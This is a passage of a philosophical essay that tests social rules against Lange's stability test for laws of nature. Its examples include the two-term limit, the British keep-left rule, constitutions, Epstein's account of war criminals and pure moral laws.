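Since 1951 nobody has served more than two terms, but only one president had done so before then. It is therefore not obvious how much the amendment has changed. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, a study of Latin American politics, offer a way of measuring this. Let *io* be the outcome with an institution in place, and *po* the outcome we would expect without it. The institution's strength S is the distance between them:

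> S = io − po.

Brinks and colleagues measure an institution's strength by how far outcomes differ from what would happen if it disappeared or something else replaced it, which may differ from what happened before it existed. They do not use the proportion of its goal that the institution achieves, because a rule that required almost nothing would then count as very strong. In 2015, for example, Peru banned the re-election of mayors and governors. Politicians complied, but the ban made little difference because voters had rarely re-elected incumbents anyway.

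Brinks and colleagues include among their cases of non-compliance a French law of 2000 that required parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates. Parties that did not comply had to pay a fine, which the large parties could afford. One conservative leader said the party would rather pay than lose elections. Brinks and colleagues conclude that S, their measure of an institution's strength, practically disappears in such cases.

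That seems right for some of the large parties, but not for the law as a whole. Women made up about 23 per cent of candidates for the National Assembly in 1997 and about 39 per cent in 2002. If their share would have stayed at 23 per cent without the law, S was 16 of the 27 percentage points needed for equality. If it would have risen to 30 per cent, S was only 9 points. (Women's share of the seats rose much less, from about 11 to 12 per cent, because parties can nominate women where they expect to lose.) The measure is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without the law.

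The effect of the two-term limit is even harder to measure, because the old custom might have continued without the amendment. Brinks and colleagues say that when a legal rule coincides with a social norm, we need evidence that the outcome might have been different despite the norm. Franklin Roosevelt's third and fourth victories provide some. Eisenhower and Bill Clinton were both popular at the end of their second terms and might have won again. But we don't know whether they would have run, or whether the custom would have recovered after Roosevelt, so the amendment may have prevented several third terms or none.

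Hindriks instead measures how firmly people would comply under pressure. For a rule that people are tempted to break, he defines strength as the weight they give the rule divided by the least weight that would make them comply, which is roughly what they would gain by breaking it. In his example, students gain 10 by cheating in an exam. At one university, they give a weight of 4 to the risk of punishment and 2 to the honour code itself, so the strength is 6/10 = 0.6 and cheating is widespread. At another, they give the same weight to the risk of punishment but 8 to the code, so the strength is 12/10 = 1.2 and students do not cheat.

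In the theft example, the strength is 8/5 = 1.6. People would still not steal if the gain rose from 5 to 7, but they would if it rose to 9. Now suppose they also come to think theft is wrong, and give this a weight of 10. On Hindriks's measure, the strength rises to 18/5 = 3.6. But nobody would now steal even without a fine, so on the measure Brinks and colleagues propose, the strength of the law against theft falls to zero.

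Something like this may have happened in Singapore, which banned chewing gum in 1992 and introduced heavy fines. According to Hindriks, people at first stopped littering because of the sanctions, but later took pride in keeping the city clean. Brinks and colleagues suggest that the strongest institutions may be those that change attitudes so much that the rule is no longer needed. A low S today can therefore result from a rule's earlier success.

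They also count an institution as weak if politicians keep changing it to suit themselves. The Dominican Republic banned presidents from serving consecutive terms in 1994, allowed a second term in 2002, restored the ban in 2009 and lifted it again in 2015. While the ban was in force, a sitting president who tried to stand again would have been ineligible, just as Eisenhower would have been in 1960. But if a president with enough support in Congress had wanted to stand again, the ban might not have stayed in force. In 2015 President Danilo Medina wanted to stand again and had that support, so Congress changed the constitution, and he won a second term the following year.

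## Whether a body of institutional rules can pass the test

A set of truths passes Lange's test of stability if all its members would still have held under every supposition consistent with the set. The test is about whether truths would hold up under different circumstances, as the Dominican ban on consecutive terms did not when a president wanted it gone. Lange devised the test for laws of nature, and neither he nor, it seems, anyone else has applied it to a traffic rule. The British rule that drivers keep left is a good one to try, because it is simple and hardly anyone objects to it.

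### Keeping left in Britain

"Keep left" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false and cannot belong to a set of truths. But we can apply the test to two related truths, that nearly everyone who drives in Britain keeps left and that British law requires them to.

The truth about conduct, that British drivers keep left, fails the test. Suppose they had all come to expect one another to keep right. This supposition is consistent with that truth, since they could logically have kept left anyway and crashed. But they would almost certainly have kept right.

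The truth about the law survives that kind of change better. If half the drivers in Leeds had kept right yesterday, they would have broken the rule, but it would still have been in force. But Parliament might have made a different rule. The Highway Act of 1835 made it an offence in England and Wales for drivers not to keep left when they met other traffic. Suppose Parliament had told them to keep right instead. That supposition is consistent with British law requiring them to keep left today, because a later Parliament could have reversed the decision. But probably none would have, and the law would now require drivers to keep right.

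We can try to repair the set by adding the facts that Parliament chose the left in 1835 and that no later Parliament has changed this. The supposition then contradicts the set, so we can ignore it. But Parliament was largely confirming an existing custom. The Lord Mayor had ordered traffic on London Bridge to keep left in 1722. If carters had been used to keeping right, Parliament would probably have chosen the right, so we also have to add the carters' habits, and then whatever caused them.

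The fact that no later Parliament changed the rule also depends on other facts. Sweden switched sides in 1967, partly because its neighbours drove on the right. If Britain had shared a land border with France, it might have done the same. So we have to add the existence of the English Channel, and then the floods that apparently broke through a ridge of chalk between Dover and Calais several hundred thousand years ago.

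The laws of nature allow Parliament to choose either side of the road, so it is an accident that the keep-left rule is in force. The same is true of any rule that people could have declined to make. If Lange's general argument about accidents is right, no set containing such a rule is stable unless it includes every sub-nomic truth.

### What lawyers take for granted

A solicitor defending a driver may ask what the law would have required if her client had been on private land, or if a police officer had waved him across the road, but not what it would have required if Parliament had chosen the right-hand side of the road in 1835. The rule does much better on the test if we consider only the suppositions that matter to her. Lange allows a similar restriction for sciences such as island biogeography, whose laws have to hold only under suppositions of interest to the field.

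He also lets these laws have exceptions that nobody has listed in full. His example is an institution, the eighteenth-century British navy, in which only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had distinguished himself as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". The keep-left rule also has exceptions for overtaking, avoiding obstacles and the like, so together with the other rules of traffic law, it could be stable for the purpose of advising drivers.

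But some ordinary accidental facts also pass this version of the test. Suppose a haulage firm wants to know when a lorry would have reached Leeds if it had left earlier, carried a lighter load or met less traffic. The M1 motorway would have taken the same route in every case, and the firm has no reason to ask what would have happened if engineers had built it elsewhere. So for the firm's purposes, "the M1 passes close to Leicester" is as stable as the keep-left rule is for the solicitor's. Yet a highway's route is a standard example of an accidental fact that people take for granted in some conversations.

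Lange requires the laws of a field to capture the main causes of what the field studies. This does not exclude the fact about the motorway's route, because the route has a large effect on how long the journey takes. We also can't exclude that fact for being about one particular road, since the keep-left rule is about one particular country.

If we consider the purposes of lawyers in general, the keep-left rule fails the test. Lawyers who draft legislation often ask what the law would have been had Parliament voted differently, as do citizens deciding how to vote, and the rule does not hold under those suppositions. But if we consider only the purposes of lawyers who advise drivers, the motorway passes too. The obvious difference between the rule and the motorway is that people treat the rule as a standard and criticise those who break it, which has nothing to do with how robust the rule is.

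### Constitutions and statutes

Another way to defend the analogy is to look for something more permanent behind the rules that change. Lange argues that laws of nature cannot change, and his argument suggests where to look. He imagines that the force between two electrons at rest has one strength until the universe is 10⁻¹⁰ seconds old and another strength afterwards. Could the law have changed at that moment? To give this idea a fair chance, he requires a law only to be true of its own period, while keeping the rest of the definition of stability. We can put the argument in terms of Swedish roads:

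1. Suppose that "drivers must keep left" was stable for the period before the switch in 1967, and that "drivers must keep right" has been stable for the period since.
2. Suppose also that one more person had driven through Stockholm in 1970. This is consistent with both rules.
3. If the old rule was stable, the law would have required her to keep left.
4. If the new rule is stable, the law would have required her to keep right.

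The two conclusions cannot both be true. For the electrons, Lange infers that neither temporary statement was ever a law, and that the real law, which never changes, specifies the strength of the force at every age of the universe, or at every temperature. In Sweden, the driver would have had to keep right in 1970, so the old rule was not stable even for its own period. But perhaps there was a permanent rule behind it, that drivers must keep to whichever side the legislature last prescribed.

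Constitutional rules are more robust than statutes, because they hold under many suppositions that would change a statute. Physics has similar levels of law. When Ehrenfest imagined a different law of gravity, he assumed that Newton's second law would still have held. Similarly, if Parliament had told drivers to keep right, British courts would still have applied what Parliament enacted, and if Congress had set a different rate of income tax, American presidents would still have had to be at least 35.

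However, people can change constitutional rules too. In Britain an ordinary Act of Parliament is often enough. Parliament fixed the interval between general elections in 2011 and abandoned the arrangement in 2022. The US constitution is much harder to amend, but it still does not form a stable set. If Americans in 1971 had been as keen on younger presidents as they were on younger voters, the states might well have lowered the minimum age for presidents, since they took just over three months that year to ratify an amendment lowering the voting age to 18. This supposition is consistent with the constitution's rules. Simply supposing that an amendment had lowered the minimum age to 30 and that nobody had reversed it would beg the question, because under Article Five's rules for amendments it would contradict the rule that a president must be 35.

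Perhaps only the rule for making changes is stable. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued similarly that, in nature, if an apparent law changed, unchanging deeper laws must have governed the change. Lange replies that Americans could amend Article Five by following Article Five. So a rule that governs every change need not survive all of them.

Sometimes people replace the highest rule without following it. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, an amendment needed the agreement of every state. The present constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had accepted it, and the new government began work in 1789, when two states had still not done so.

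There is also a formal problem. Lange proved that of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. Neither Britain's constitutional rules nor France's contain the other's, so at most one country could have a stable constitution. Each legal system can have its own levels, some more robust than others, but these cannot be levels of necessity in Lange's sense.

### Was Genghis Khan a war criminal?

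So far, rules have failed the test because people might not have made them. But the philosopher Brian Epstein thinks that some social categories apply even in situations where nobody has done what it takes to establish them. In *Anchoring versus Grounding* (2019), he defends this view with the example of a judge who must decide whether the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić is a war criminal. The judge has to know what Mladić did, such as whether he ordered the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. She also has to know the criteria for being a war criminal, such as whether a war crime can happen only during a war. Those criteria depend on treaties, past judgments, the customs of states and much else.

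Epstein says that Mladić's actions "ground" the fact that he is a war criminal, while treaties, judgments and customs "anchor" the conditions for being one. The anchors fix the category, but they do not have to be present wherever it applies. Genghis Khan ordered the slaughter of the people of Nishapur in 1221, more than seven centuries before the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and we can still call him a war criminal. For Epstein, we could do so even if nobody had ever adopted the conventions or anything like them. He likewise says that in a world with pigs but no people, the pigs would still be unkosher.

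If Epstein is right, a rule still seems to hold when we suppose that nobody enacted it, because we would judge the imagined situation by the conditions that people have actually established. But this works better for war crimes than for traffic. If Parliament had chosen driving on the right in 1835, we would not say that millions of British drivers were now breaking the law by keeping right.

Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian Epstein’s The Ant Trap*, makes the related objection that although we can apply our present standards to another time, as Epstein does, we can also use the standards of that time. Many historians consider it anachronistic to call the emperor Caligula a war criminal unless he broke whatever rules governed warfare in his day. Once humanity has died out, a dollar bill will no longer be a dollar, though the Bureau of Engraving and Printing will still have printed it.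 Hawley concludes that we do not need a special anchoring relation to explain this, because we can hold either kind of fact fixed and vary the other.

Jonathan Schaffer also rejects the special relation. He holds that what Mladić did and the facts Epstein calls anchors both help make it true that Mladić is a war criminal. This seems to imply that without the conventions, Genghis Khan would not have been a war criminal. But Schaffer accepts Epstein's verdict about Khan and, as Epstein reports, offers two ways to explain it.

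One explanation is that being a war criminal is a hidden relation between a person and a rule. Khan could violate our rule in a world that lacks it, just as someone in a world where Schaffer was never born could still be taller than Schaffer actually is. The other is that the conventions define the term "war criminal". Once the term has a meaning, we can use it to describe any situation, including one where nobody has the term.

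Epstein answers that the hidden relation makes it unclear which society's rule we should use in each case. He also argues against the appeal to definitions, since judges consult custom and precedent as well as a statute's text. Some social categories also exist before anyone has a word for them. Americans do not eat cats, dogs or most insects, and anthropologists could discover the limits of this taboo before anyone named the category "un-American food".

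These are reasonable objections to Schaffer, but they do not show that rules are analogous to laws. Whichever explanation is correct, Khan's actions in the imagined world meet conditions that are in force in ours, but it does not follow that those conditions would have been in force there. Besides, a rule that nobody has adopted can be applied in the same way. I could invent a rule that everyone must drive in the middle of the road, and nearly every driver in any imaginable Britain would break it. Epstein would say that my rule has no anchors, so it does not establish a real social category. But then the anchors that distinguish real rules from invented ones are the very facts that might have been otherwise.

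Raven (2024), in *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, argues that we can accept Epstein's verdict about Khan without the special relation of anchoring. He compares the rule about war crimes to the statement that Socrates does not exist. That statement is true of a situation in which Socrates was never born, although on some views nobody there could have stated it, because there would have been no Socrates for it to be about. Similarly, the rule can be true of a situation in which nobody could have stated it.

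Raven adds that social rules may have an unusual kind of necessity. Now that states have adopted the conventions, the conditions for being a war criminal apply to every possible situation. But states might not have adopted them, and then those conditions might not have been necessary. If so, the rule is necessary only by luck. Lange put nested conditionals into his definition to exclude this kind of luck. So even if Raven is right about the necessity of social rules, it is not the kind that laws of nature have.

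### Moral laws

Most people think it would still have been wrong to torture people for fun if every parliament had allowed it. Moral laws are therefore better candidates for stability than the rule of the road. However, many moral principles depend on ordinary facts. In *Against Moral Contingentism*, Väyrynen (2021) points out that kicking dogs for fun would not have been wrong if dogs had had shells like armadillos and had not minded. A principle that would have held whatever dogs were like has to be more general. Philosophers call such principles pure moral laws. They disagree about what these are, but candidates include Kant's categorical imperative and the utilitarian principle that we ought to maximize happiness.

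Gideon Rosen proposes that a truth is normatively necessary if it is "fact-independent", meaning that it would have held whatever the non-normative facts had been. These facts include what people do, feel and believe, and the laws of physics. So if the utilitarian principle is normatively necessary, it would have held even if gravity had been twice as strong.

Rosen's condition is closer to nomic preservation than to stability, because it fixes the range of suppositions in advance. It requires pure moral laws to hold under every non-normative supposition but, unlike stability, does not cover suppositions that are partly about morality.

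Lange thinks that every genuine kind of necessity corresponds to a stable set. He lists moral necessity with logical, conceptual and mathematical necessity, and takes them all to be stronger than the necessity of natural laws. His example of a moral necessity is that one ought not to torture babies to death for fun.

The ranking matters because the moral laws and the laws of physics, like the British and French constitutions, cannot both form stable sets unless one set contains the other. If either torture for fun had been permissible or like charges had attracted each other, the moral law against such torture and the physical law that like charges repel could not both have held, so only one could have taken priority.

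Lange holds that every stable set of natural laws contains the moral truths, so he ranks morality above physics. But it is also natural to say that like charges would still have repelled each other if torture had been permissible, so this ranking may seem arbitrary. Lange can agree about the charges, since a law may happen to hold under a supposition even when its kind of necessity does not require it to. But if we suppose only that either morality or physics had failed, he has to deny that physics would be the one that still held. Our moral convictions do not clearly settle whether he is right, since few people have considered whether it would be more outlandish for torture to be permissible or for like charges to attract.

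Someone might accept that moral principles are this robust but deny that they are laws. In *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws*, Luke Robinson argues against treating them as generalizations, even of a special kind that explain things or support counterfactuals. He thinks principles do things that generalizations cannot do by themselves, such as explaining certain facts, supporting counterfactuals in particular ways and accounting for the necessary connection between a reason and an obligation. For example, a promise seems to create an obligation to keep it. The generalization that everyone who makes a promise ought to keep it states that promises and obligations go together, but does not explain what connects them.

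The objection resembles the complaint that Humean laws only summarise events. It is strongest against the view that moral principles are the best summary of particular moral facts, which is one of the views Robinson rejects. The objection shows at most that something other than the generalization about promises would have to explain its counterfactual robustness, not that the generalization lacks it. Many philosophers say the same about the robustness of laws of nature.

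Väyrynen argues against the view that pure moral laws are contingent. Rosen and some others hold that these laws would have been the same whatever the non-moral facts were, but could still have been different. On this view, two worlds could be alike in every non-moral respect but differ in what is right. For example, pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five people might be wrong in our world but right in the other.

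Väyrynen imagines that he has a counterpart in the other world, called Wayne, who is exactly like him in all non-moral respects. Why should Väyrynen refuse to push while Wayne pushes? His argument that contingentists cannot answer this runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral requirements have an authority over us that the rules of a club do not have.
2. If they have this authority, it cannot depend on something arbitrary.
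3. On the contingentist view, Väyrynen and Wayne are subject to different moral laws although there is no other relevant difference between them.
4. The usual arguments for and against pushing, such as that more people would survive or that we must not treat a person as a mere means, are equally good in both worlds.
5. So which moral law has authority over each of them depends on something arbitrary, namely which world he happens to live in.

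Contingentists can point out that laws of nature may also differ between worlds for no deeper reason, and hardly anyone finds this troubling. Väyrynen replies that the cases are different because nobody chooses which laws of nature to follow. Wayne can consider the arguments against pushing and decide to act on them, but he has no such choice about the law of gravity.

This reply explains why contingency might be harmless in physics but troubling in ethics. It also fits traffic rules, which can differ arbitrarily between countries and still serve their purpose. British drivers need to avoid one another, so they have a good reason to keep left, even though keeping right would have worked just as well. Wayne has no similar reason to follow the moral law of his own world.

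But making moral laws necessary does not by itself explain their authority. Väyrynen and Wayne would be subject to the same laws, so there would be no unexplained difference between them, but we could still ask why either of them should care about those laws. For example, it is necessary that there is no largest prime number, and this gives nobody a reason to push or not to push.
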